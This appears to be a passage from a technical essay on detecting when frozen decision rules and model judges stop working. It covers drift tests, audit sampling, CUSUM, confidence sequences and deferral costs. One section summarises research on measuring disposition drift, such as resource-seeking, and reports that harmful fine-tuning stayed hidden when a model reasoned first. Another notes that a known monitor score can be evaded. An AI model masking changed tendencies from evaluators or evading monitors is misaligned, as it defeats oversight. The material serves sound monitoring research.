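Their method, black-box shift estimation, assumes *label shift*. The correct answers become more or less common, but cases with a given correct answer look the same as before. In symbols, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) doesn't. A fixed classifier then makes each kind of mistake at its old rate, so

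> new share of answer j = Σ (old rate of answer j when the correct answer is i) × (new share of correct answer i)

The shop observes the left side and knows the old rates from reviewed cases, which leaves only the new shares to solve for.

Take the stricter refund rule, which rejects a customer's fourth request in a month. Suppose reviewed labels show that it rejects 75% of fraudulent requests and 1.5% of honest ones. Fraud is normally 1% of requests, so the rule normally rejects about 2.2%. One week it rejects 4%. If *f* is the new share of fraud, then

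> 0.04 = 0.75 f + 0.015 (1 − f)

and *f* is 3.4%. The same rates imply that the rule's accuracy has slipped from 98.3% to 97.7%, and nobody has had to review a new case.

The equation can be solved only because 75% and 1.5% differ. With more than two answers, the matrix of rates must be invertible. The original refund rule approves fraudulent and honest requests alike, so its answers provide no information about fraud.

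Label shift is a reasonable assumption when the correct answer produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. It is reasonable for fraud until fraudsters adapt. If fraud triples to 3% but is spread over more accounts, and the rule catches only 25% of it, the rule still rejects 2.2% of requests and the estimated fraud rate stays at about 1%. The assumption also fails when policy changes. After the return window is cut to 14 days, ordinary scarf returns made on day 20 also deserve rejection. Later work such as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still builds on the same assumption and equation.

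### Distance for typed text

Neither test works directly on the reasons that customers type, since almost every reason is new. Nearest-neighbor distance gets around this in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each reason into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.
2. The shop stores the lists for a few hundred requests from the period on which it built the rule.
3. For each new reason, it measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest stored one.
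4. It calls a reason unfamiliar if that distance exceeds 95% of the distances for other requests from the original period.

About 5% of reasons should count as unfamiliar if nothing changes. That share could rise if a faulty batch of chargers catches fire, or if many customers start writing in Spanish about scarves that don't fit, even though the refund rule never uses the reason.

### SHIFT-JEV

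Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, combined several of these tests in a system that monitors a language model's decisions. The model picks from a list of options and gives each a probability. For each decision, the system records four groups of signals:

- *Uncertainty* covers how spread out the probabilities are (their entropy), the highest probability, the lead of the top option over the second, and the number of options.
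- *Format* is the probability that the model puts on valid options rather than on some other text.
- *Consistency* is whether the decision stays the same when the options appear in a different order.
- *Input drift* is the nearest-neighbor distance of the text.

A frozen rule has no probabilities, so it lacks the first two groups, and it has no list of options to reorder. Only the distance can still be used, and the shop would need a separate embedding model to compute it.

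Three kinds of detector monitor the stream of decisions. CUSUM adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. The second runs KS tests on windows of 25 decisions, and the third runs a chi-squared test on the predicted labels in windows of 50. Saeed and colleagues set each alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would raise an alarm.

They then tested the detectors on streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector detected the shift, first for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then for a 4-billion-parameter one.

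| Detector | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | New mix of correct answers | Altered option list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on highest probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 9%, 5% | 4%, 4% |
| CUSUM on distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Chi-squared on predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

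Only the chi-squared test detected a change in the mix of correct answers, after about 36 cases. The individual articles looked familiar and the model was as confident as before, so only the totals for each answer had changed. This is encouraging for frozen rules, because the chi-squared test and the distance both work without the model's probabilities. But the results for new subject areas probably overstate how well the chi-squared test would work with a frozen rule. The test had a separate category for previously unseen labels, and one new subject introduced 77 of them. A frozen rule can only give its old answers, so it would never put anything in that category.

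The false-alarm rates of 6% and 10% are three and five streams out of 50, so both are compatible with a true rate of 5%. The refund rule makes 6,000 decisions a day, enough for 15 streams of 400. Even at 5%, a shop that used the same alarm levels would get at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

#### The abstention guarantee

SHIFT-JEV also lets the model decline to answer when a risk score exceeds a limit. To set that limit, Saeed and colleagues split a set of labeled cases in two. They use the first half to fit the score and propose limits, and the second half to test those limits from strictest to loosest. A limit passes if an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered cases is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last limit that passed.

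With a target of 10%, this procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a limit that keeps the true error rate at or below 10%, provided the labeled and new cases are *exchangeable*. This roughly means that they come from the same population and their order carries no information. A shift the system hasn't seen before breaks that condition. In tests on shifted cases, the smaller model exceeded the target error rate in 4 of 27 tests, although it answered only 33% of the cases. The larger model exceeded it in 6 of 27, although it answered only 60%. With a target of 5%, both models declined to answer almost all cases.

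When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, both models still answered about 60% of the time. A frozen rule would do worse because it never declines a case it covers.

### Why a change in the answers alone is invisible

Suppose the correct answers change while the requests stay the same. The refund shop cuts its window to 14 days, and customers who haven't noticed keep sending the same mix of amounts, days and products. A monitor sees a batch of requests X and the rule's answers *r(X)*. The distribution of X is the same as before. The rule is fixed, so the distribution of *r(X)* is also the same. Any test the monitor runs is a calculation on these two things, and it therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as it did before the change:

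> P(alarm | the answers changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed) = false-alarm rate

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the new policy only by chance, 5% of the time. A better test or a larger sample wouldn't help, because the data contain no difference to find.

Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. The monitors tracked a simple model's inputs, scores and confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcome, default or repayment, for up to 25% of the loans in a year. All four measures stayed the same in every year. This was certain in advance because the monitoring code doesn't use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the code. It is still a useful illustration of how these monitors can miss a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same.

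Real policy changes usually affect the inputs too. Once customers hear about the 14-day limit, many will stop sending late requests, and a KS test on the number of days will detect the change. But that alarm depends on how customers react, and it doesn't measure how many of the remaining late requests the rule wrongly approves.

A monitor with access to correct answers can still have blind spots if it reduces each case to one score. Suppose it tracks the gap between each parcel's predicted and actual shipping cost. If parcels get heavier and their costs rise as predicted, the gaps look the same even though both weights and costs have changed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a whole line of such shifts. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) extends the point to every fixed score of this kind and warns that someone who knows the score can design a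 shift to evade it. A fraud ring could do much the same to the refund shop by copying the amounts and timing of ordinary customers.

### Large shifts that do no harm

Inputs can also change a great deal while the rule stays good enough. Suppose reviewed cases from before the sale show that the refund rule is 99.5% accurate under $30 and 97% accurate from $30 to $40. In the table of refund amounts, the second group grows from 20% to 40% of the requests under $40. If late requests have the same mix of amounts, the rule's accuracy goes from

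> 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 97% = 99.0%

to

> 0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 97% = 98.5%

The KS test gave overwhelming evidence of change, but the rule still meets the shop's 98% standard. This calculation is worth running after any alarm because it needs only old labels and new counts. It assumes that the correct answer to a given request hasn't changed, which the shop can't check without new labels.

Rabanser and colleagues found similar cases. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. The detectors correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detectors even found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had treated the two sets as interchangeable, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.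 The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but it was harmless.

People tire of alarms like these, which can stay on for years. In Solozobov's loan data, without any artificial changes, the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year after 2008, and the combined alarm was at "critical" from 2011 to 2018. Some of that drift may have hurt the model, but an alarm that stays on for eight years can't show when. Part of the problem was that every year was compared with 2008, whereas a lender would normally update the baseline.

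### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Newer monitors are designed to raise an alarm only when accuracy is at risk. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one called D3M, which is based on disagreement between models. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data. If they start to disagree on new cases, the training data probably wasn't enough to determine the answers, and the deployed model's predictions for those cases may be unreliable.

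D3M learns a range of plausible settings for the last layer of a neural network. For a batch of familiar cases, it draws many versions of the layer from that range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on other familiar batches gives a normal range for the maximum disagreement rate. D3M raises an alarm if the maximum for a new batch is higher than, say, 95% of those for familiar batches. The proof that D3M flags harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct answers, as any such proof must, given the impossibility argument.

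*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, CALD, for monitoring models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original answers on a new batch while staying correct on a set of labeled, familiar cases. These goals conflict when the new batch resembles the familiar cases, so if retraining achieves both unusually well, the batch is probably unlike the old data.

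The researchers tested CALD on seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful, and seven that they counted as harmless. These are averages of their reported alarm rates:

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 86% | 86% |
| Joint test on all features (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Test on predicted probabilities | 88% | 53% |
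| CALD on the model TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |

Nearest-neighbor distance could not tell the two groups apart. SHIFT-JEV, by Saeed and colleagues, reports a similar result: distance detected new subjects very well but predicted wrong answers hardly better than chance. CALD did clearly better on one of the two models. Its settings for these results were chosen partly using the shifted data, though average detection was reportedly similar with a fixed setting.

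Two of the "harmless" shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points. A drop that large would be a serious failure for a refund rule that has to stay above 98%, so the shop would want some of the alarms that the table counts as false.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this type can be perfect. A shift lowers accuracy only if it increases the share of cases that the model gets wrong. If all the rule's mistakes are on costumes, adding a few hundred costumes lowers its accuracy, but adding many coats does not. Without labels, a monitor can measure how much the cases have changed but not whether more of them are now the kind the rule gets wrong.

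Neither method works on a frozen rule, which has no layers to vary or retrain, but a shop could still look for disagreement between rules. Several candidate rules often fit past decisions equally well, such as a rule against refunds on gift cards and the $25 rule that happens to match it. The shop can use the first and run the second in shadow mode. The two will start to disagree once the $30 gift card goes on sale, which the shop can detect without new labels. But if management decides to allow refunds on gift cards, both rules will still reject refunds on the $25 ones, so they won't disagree on those.

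## Detecting errors by re-judging a sample of decisions

The model never receives the requests that the refund rule covers, so it can't catch the rule's mistakes. A rule that approved every refund at any price would run even longer without a model call. A long run without model calls, like the 22 hours that Kuro reported for mushi, therefore shows that the rules matched every event but not that they decided any of them correctly.

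Tests on unlabeled records can't fill this gap, so somebody has to judge some of the rule's decisions again, as Meta does every night.

### An audit of 300 decisions a week

Suppose a clerk re-judges a random 300 of the rule's 42,000 decisions each week. The refund rule only approves requests, so the shop mixes in some that the model rejected. Otherwise the clerk would know the rule's answer before reading the request.

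Take 2% as the rule's normal error rate, the most that the shop's 98% standard allows. The audit then finds six errors in an average week. If the rate rises to 5%, it finds 15 on average. Both counts vary by chance, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of reaching each possible alarm level:

| Errors that raise an alarm | False alarm in a normal week | Detection in a week at 5% |
|---|---|---|
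| 10 or more | 8.2% | 94% |
| 12 or more | 1.9% | 82% |
| 14 or more | 0.3% | 64% |
| 17 or more | 0.014% | 33% |

If the shop sets the alarm at 12 errors, it gets about one false alarm a year and has a 3% chance of missing the rise two weeks in a row. Each missed week adds about 1,260 mistakes, which would cost $31,500 if they were all wrongly approved refunds of $25. A shop that expects such a rise every year might prefer to set the alarm at 10 errors, despite getting a false alarm about every three months.

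#### A hundred rules

Now suppose the shop has 100 rules and audits 300 decisions from each every week. If 12 errors in a rule's sample set off the alarm, the shop gets about two false alarms in a normal week, and there is an 85% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to 17 errors cuts that chance to 1.4%, but the shop then takes three weeks on average to notice that a rule's error rate has risen to 5%.

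*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a team that investigates each alarm separately and can tolerate a few wasted checks. However, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the alarm level has to keep rising to maintain this guarantee, so in a system that runs for years, a late change can take a long time to detect.

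Auditing 300 decisions for each of 100 rules also means 30,000 judgments a week. If the shop can audit only 300 in total, each rule gets three. Suppose an alarm is raised when at least two of the three are errors. There would be about one false alarm every eight weeks across all the rules. A rule that suddenly starts getting half its decisions wrong would have a 50% chance of being caught each week. But a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% would have only a 0.7% chance of being caught each week, so it would go unnoticed for more than two years on average.

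Pooling the audits of all 100 rules doesn't solve this. If one rule's error rate jumps from 2% to 50% and the rules handle equal numbers of cases, the overall rate rises only from 2% to about 2.5%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in monitors of a language-model product after simulating a mild drop in quality on one topic. A monitor of the overall average never detected the drop, even when a strong model judged 30% of the items. Monitors that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same number of judgments.

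### Sampling more where errors are likely

The shop can get more out of 300 audits by dividing the rule's decisions into groups, or *strata*, and sampling some more heavily than others. Take the Halloween costumes, which customers can return only within 14 days. They make up 2,100 of the rule's 44,100 weekly decisions, so a plain random sample of 300 would include only about 14. Suppose the shop instead audits 100 costumes and 200 other items:

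| Group | Decisions a week | Audits | Errors found | Decisions each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costumes | 2,100 | 100 | 50 | 21 |
| Everything else | 42,000 | 200 | 2 | 210 |

The raw error rate is 52 out of 300, or 17%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many costumes. To correct for this, the shop multiplies each error by the number of decisions that its audit represents:

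> (50 × 21 + 2 × 210) / 44,100 = 3.3%

The stratified sample also gives a more precise estimate than a plain one, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.0. More usefully, the audit shows that half of the costume refunds are wrong, compared with 1% of the others.

The drawback is that one more error among the other items would raise the estimate by almost half a point. If the shop stopped auditing those items, weighting could not make up for the missing information. Every decision therefore needs some chance of being sampled, including those nobody suspects.

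Another option is to increase the sampling rate as evidence of a problem builds up. Li tested this and found that it required little re-judging, but for the faintest drift it did no better than a fixed rate with the same amount of re-judging.

### Adding up small signs with CUSUM

The weekly alarm ignores earlier weeks, so an audit that finds 11 errors three weeks running never sets it off. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", carries the evidence forward. Suppose the clerk audits 50 decisions a day, six days a week. The average number of errors a day is 1 at the normal rate and 2.5 at a 5% rate. The shop picks an allowance between the two, say 2, and updates a running total each day:

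> new total = max(0, old total + today's errors − 2)

Normal days pull the total back to zero, and a run of bad days pushes it up. In this invented series, the error rate rises to 5% on day 7:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

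The three errors on day 5 are a chance event, and the total is back to zero a day later. With an alarm limit of 3, the shop finds out on day 10. With a limit of 4, it finds out on day 11. The averages over many such series show what each limit costs:

| Alarm limit | Working days to detect a rise to 5% | Working days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 167 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 620 |
| 5 | 8.7 | about 2,300 |

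Raising the limit by one adds less than two days of delay and makes false alarms almost four times rarer. The weekly alarm at 12 errors takes 7.3 working days on average to detect a rise that starts on a Monday, and gives a false alarm about every 320 working days. CUSUM with a limit of 4 is slightly faster and gives half as many false alarms from the same 300 audits.

An exponentially weighted moving average works in a similar way. Each day, the shop multiplies the old average by, say, 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the new error count, so old audits gradually lose influence. A weight of 0.2 on the new count is a common choice, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. A higher weight makes the average respond faster but also noisier.

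### Detectors that set their own baseline

CUSUM needs a normal error rate to compare with. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed for models that keep learning, takes its baseline from the stream itself. After each audit *i*, it calculates the share of errors so far, *p*, and the standard deviation of that share:

> s = √( p(1 − p) / i )

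It stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning if the current sum reaches the stored *p* plus twice the stored *s*, and signals drift if the sum reaches the stored *p* plus three times the stored *s*. The model then retrains on only the examples since the warning. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree retrained this way had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for one trained on all the earlier data.

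A frozen rule doesn't retrain, but the shop's engineers could still use the warning date to decide which audits to read first. However, *p* averages over the whole history, so the longer a rule has worked well, the longer the method takes to detect a rise in its error rate. If errors arrive at exactly their average rates, the method needs about 610 audits to detect a rise from 2% to 5% after ten normal weeks. After a normal year it needs about 1,250, which is more than four weeks of audits.

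ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, give the limit as

> √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

where *n* is the length of the window, *m* is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. Nobody has to guess in advance how fast the error rate will change.

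But this limit is very cautious for rare errors. With 2,700 old audits, 300 new ones and δ at 5%, the error rate would have to rise by 10.7 percentage points before ADWIN detected it. To detect a rise of three points, ADWIN would need about 7,800 audits on each side of the change, and those after the change would take half a year to collect. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a 2% error rate varies much less from sample to sample than a 50% rate.

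### Alarms that stay valid however often someone looks

If an engineer runs an ordinary 5% test after every audit, the chance of at least one false alarm rises far above 5%, because each test can raise one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that such a test will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable. In Li's experiments, a standard test repeated after every new result raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

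The solution is easiest to understand as a bet against the rule. Someone starts with $1 and stakes it on the error rate being 5% instead of 2%. Every correct decision multiplies the money by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and every error multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

> 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) + 0.02 × (0.05/0.02) = 1

so the bet makes no money on average. At a lower error rate it loses money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the $1 ever growing to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can check the balance after every audit, forever, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the true rate is 5% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 200 audits.

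Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits on the error rate that hold at all times at once. Their test needs no guess about the new error rate. It has four steps:

1. Use a set of labeled old cases to calculate an upper limit on the old error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest rise that doesn't matter.
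3. After each new label or batch of labels, update a lower limit on the new error rate.
4. Raise an alarm when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the refund rule's old error rate is at most 2.5% and the tolerance is one point, the alarm goes off once the audits show that the new rate is above 3.5%. The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. When Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images of digits to a neural network, the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was shifting the digit, which was arguably the mildest to human eyes.

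A bet that has run for a long time reacts slowly to new errors, a weakness similar to the Drift Detection Method's. After ten normal weeks the $1 has shrunk to almost nothing, and it would take about eight weeks of audits at a 5% error rate to build it up to $20. One remedy is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of them reaches $20. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms, if each test has a 5% false-alarm limit. CUSUM avoids the same slowness by never letting its total fall below zero.

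These guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of this kind raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasts, at every alarm level tested. It recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data next to any guarantee. The refund shop could get this number by running its alarm on audits from a few months when it knows the rule was working. Drawing the audits at random also helps, because otherwise 40 requests sent by one fraud ring in an hour would look like 40 separate pieces of evidence.

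### Who should judge the sample

All the calculations so far treat the clerk's answers as correct. If the clerk misjudges 3% of requests at random, a rule with a true error rate of 2% appears to have a rate of

> 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%

and a true rate of 5% appears as 7.7%. The rise is still easy to see, provided the shop compares the 7.7% with a baseline from the same clerk and not with the true 2%.

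Having the original teacher re-judge the decisions costs about $3 a week for 300 requests, but this measures only the rule's fidelity to the teacher. The audit would miss every mistake the rule copied from the teacher, such as refunds on downloaded software.

A model from another company would probably catch some of those mistakes, but different models share many errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rule is right. The shop could use both a model and the clerk. For $30, another model could judge 3,000 decisions a week. If it disagreed with the rule on 150, the clerk could read all of those and a random 100 of the 2,850 agreements, since only the agreements can reveal mistakes that the model and the rule share. Each sampled agreement would represent 28.5 decisions in the weighted estimate. The clerk would read 250 requests instead of 300 and probably find many more of the rule's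 errors.

#### When the judge changes

If a model does the auditing, an update to that model can look like a fault in the rule. To detect such changes, Li has the current judge model rescore a fixed set of human-labeled cases, called *anchors*, at regular intervals. A new product or a new kind of customer can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge must have changed. When the main alarm and the anchor alarm go off close together, Li's system attributes them to a change in the judge, which can set off both.

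Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another without signaling the change to the monitor. The monitor detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs. In a harder test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores enough to disturb the main monitor, and the system identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The anchors must be scored often enough to reveal a changed judge before the main alarm leads engineers to blame the product.

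For the refund shop, the anchors could be 200 old requests that clerks have labeled carefully. The labels would need revising whenever the return policy changed. Otherwise, a judge that correctly applied the new 14-day window would appear to have gone wrong.

#### Weekly human ratings at Netflix

People are slow and often disagree, but a fairly small number of human judgments can be enough to monitor a very large system. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitored the language-model judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. If a judge rejected one, another model revised it up to three times, and the system dropped it if it still failed.

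Human raters reviewed about 300 explanations a week. The sample had fixed strata for explanations that passed at once, passed after revision, or were dropped by the system. It also favored newer titles, where the judges were most likely to make mistakes. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided the correct label.

Netflix then scored the judge and each rater against the majority. An alert went off if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Suppose three raters agree with the majority on 96%, 94% and 90% of the explanations. The average is 93.3% and the standard deviation is 3.1 points, so the alert goes off if the judge scores below 87.2%.

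This standard sensibly adjusts to the difficulty of the sample, since a judge's errors on cases that people also find hard shouldn't raise an alert. However, it can become very lenient. If the raters scored 98%, 90% and 79%, the judge would need only 70%, so a single careless rater could hide a real decline in the judge. The standard is also biased against the judge in one respect, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority but the judge's doesn't.

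During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judges stayed within the limits every week, including on new titles. Netflix never had to retune them, so the automatic retuning remains untested in live use. Five weeks without an alert are weak evidence of long-term stability, because even with a 45% chance of an alert each week, five weeks in a row without one would happen 5% of the time.

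The raters also found problems that the scores didn't reflect. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every requirement but still read oddly. When a problem recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines that both raters and judges follow. The refund clerk could similarly write a short note whenever a decision follows the policy but seems unreasonable.

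#### Telling a changed model from a noisy one

Before the shop blames an update for a change in the teacher or the judge, it needs to know how much the model's answers vary without one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a careful way to measure this variation, developed to detect changes in a model's general tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than a task needs. The main test has 30 questions on that tendency, each worded six ways, and a second model labels the answers.

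Kaplan first had every model answer all the questions twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice in which between 0% and 100% of the answers were subtly harmful.

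Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, this was about three points when the model reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't. The labeling model accounted for at most 16% of the noise, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better labeler. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

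The labeler can make mistakes and still be useful for comparing the model before and after an update. If it is equally biased both times, most of the bias cancels out. The comparison stops working if the labeler changes, or if the model changes only in ways the labeler can't recognise.

The most important result for an auditor concerns reasoning. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

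| Harmful share of the training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

At 75%, the model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. In a separate run, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the drop from 21 points to 5. The reasoning didn't seem to hide bad intentions, since it was acceptable about as often as the answers were. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

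The experiments used two small open models and deliberately harmful training, so ordinary updates to a hosted model may have different effects. Still, if the refund shop turns off its model's reasoning to save money, it should repeat the tests that the model passed with reasoning on, since this takes little work.

### When the correct answer arrives late

For some decisions, a clerk can't determine the correct answer from the request alone. A fraudulent refund request may look normal until the warehouse opens the parcel and finds an old shirt instead of a new one. In such cases the shop has to wait for outcomes to detect errors, so an alarm in December may be about decisions made in October.

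Recent decisions will also look too good, because there has been less time for fraud to surface. A fair comparison counts only the fraud that the shop discovers within, say, 60 days of each decision. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can handle labels that arrive late and in batches, but it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. It therefore makes sense to keep the clerk's weekly audit for mistakes that are visible at once, such as late costume returns, and to use the outcomes to detect fraud.

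Outcomes can also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitored models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners repay early, and a model's predictions become too low even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu's main test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks whether they came from the borrowers the model had rated most likely to repay early.

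For a model frozen in 2015, a monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018. It did the same for a model retrained every year, so the alarm didn't point to a problem with freezing. In April 2018, another monitor detected that the frozen model's scores had become less closely tied to repayment. A third test never raised an alarm because it looked only for a fall below a minimum Xu had set, and the link stayed above it. If only the level has changed, the lender can adjust all the predictions up or down, but if the link has weakened, someone has to review the model itself.

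Xu also finds that random variation and changes in the mix of loans could explain 70% to 78% of the monthly ups and downs in a standard measure of how well the retrained model ranked borrowers. A manager who reacted to every dip would mostly have been responding to these factors rather than to a decline in the model.

### When the correct answer never arrives

Errors are harder to detect when a rule rejects people. The stricter refund rule, for example, rejects a customer's fourth request in a month, which comes to 135 rejections a day. The shop may eventually discover that a request it approved was fraudulent, but it won't learn that a rejected request was honest unless the customer complains. If the rule started rejecting twice as many honest customers, recorded fraud might even fall slightly, and the rule would look better in the outcome data than before.

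When a person can judge a case from its contents, the solution is to audit rejections as well. Netflix's weekly sample included explanations that the system had dropped, so its raters could spot good ones that the judge had rejected. The refund clerk could likewise read some of the 135 rejected requests and look up each customer's history.

When only the outcome can show whether a rejection was right, the shop has to approve some of the requests that the rule would reject. It could pick five of the 135 at random each day, pay the refunds and see how many turn out to be fraudulent. Each would represent 27 rejections, and at $25 per refund the experiment would cost at most $125 a day. After two months the shop would have about 300 outcomes, enough to estimate the share of honest customers among those rejected to within about six percentage points. The same experiment would cost a bank much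 more, since a single bad loan can lose it thousands of dollars.

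## Handing decisions back to a model or a person

If this week's audit finds 15 errors in 300 of the refund rule's decisions, that is evidence against the rule as a whole, and the shop has to decide whether to keep using it. If the rule is working well but a request arrives for a kind of product that went on sale this morning, the fallback should review just that request. The rule may be right about it, but nobody has tested the rule on anything similar.

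Mixing up the two situations is expensive. Sending one odd request to a clerk does nothing about a rule that wrongly approves every late costume return, and suspending the rule over one odd request moves 6,000 decisions a day to the fallback. The shop has several responses to choose from, listed here from the smallest to the largest:

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Send back one case | The fallback decides this request | The request is unlike those in the rule's tests |
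| Narrow the rule | The fallback decides a group, such as all costumes | The errors fall in one group, and its correct answers vary |
| Add an exception | The rule gives a new answer for a group, such as late costumes | The correct answer for the group is clear |
| Suspend the rule | The fallback decides everything for now | Errors have risen and nobody knows why |
| Retire the rule | The fallback decides everything from now on | The rule is beyond repair or no longer worth its upkeep |

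### The cost of handing back one case

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a classifier should decline to answer. Declining carries a fixed penalty, and the classifier should decline whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. This rule leaves out the chance that whoever decides instead is also wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which the second judge never makes a mistake.

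Later research on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. A version from Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, applies to any decision procedure that is already fixed. In the terms used here, the shop should hand back a case when

> expected cost of the rule's error ≥ cost of using the fallback + expected cost of the fallback's error

Suppose each mistake costs the shop $25, whether it pays a refund it doesn't owe or loses a customer by refusing one it does owe. A clerk takes two minutes per request, which costs $1, and gets 3% wrong, so using the clerk costs $1 + 0.03 × $25 = $1.75 per request. That is worth it only when the rule has at least a 7% chance of being wrong. A model call costs one cent. The table gives the expected cost per request, assuming the rule gets 0.5%, 3% and 50% of requests wrong in the three groups and the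 model gets 0.5%, 1% and 50% wrong.

| Request | Rule | Model | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30 | $0.13 | $0.14 | $1.75 |
| $30 to $40 | $0.75 | $0.26 | $1.75 |
| Halloween costume | $12.50 | $12.51 | $1.75 |

The rule should keep handling the cheapest requests, the model should take those from $30 to $40, and the clerk should take those for costumes. Sending costume requests to the model would waste a cent each time, because nobody has given it the 14-day limit.

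Handing decisions back can also do harm. In the earlier example, a model update made the teacher refuse customers who had changed their minds, which lowered the rule's fidelity but not its accuracy. If the shop's system had suspended any rule whose fidelity dropped below 98%, all 6,000 requests would have gone to the model that had just got worse. The rule's 60 mistakes a day cost $1,500, while the model's wrong refusals alone would cost $7,500, plus $60 for the calls.

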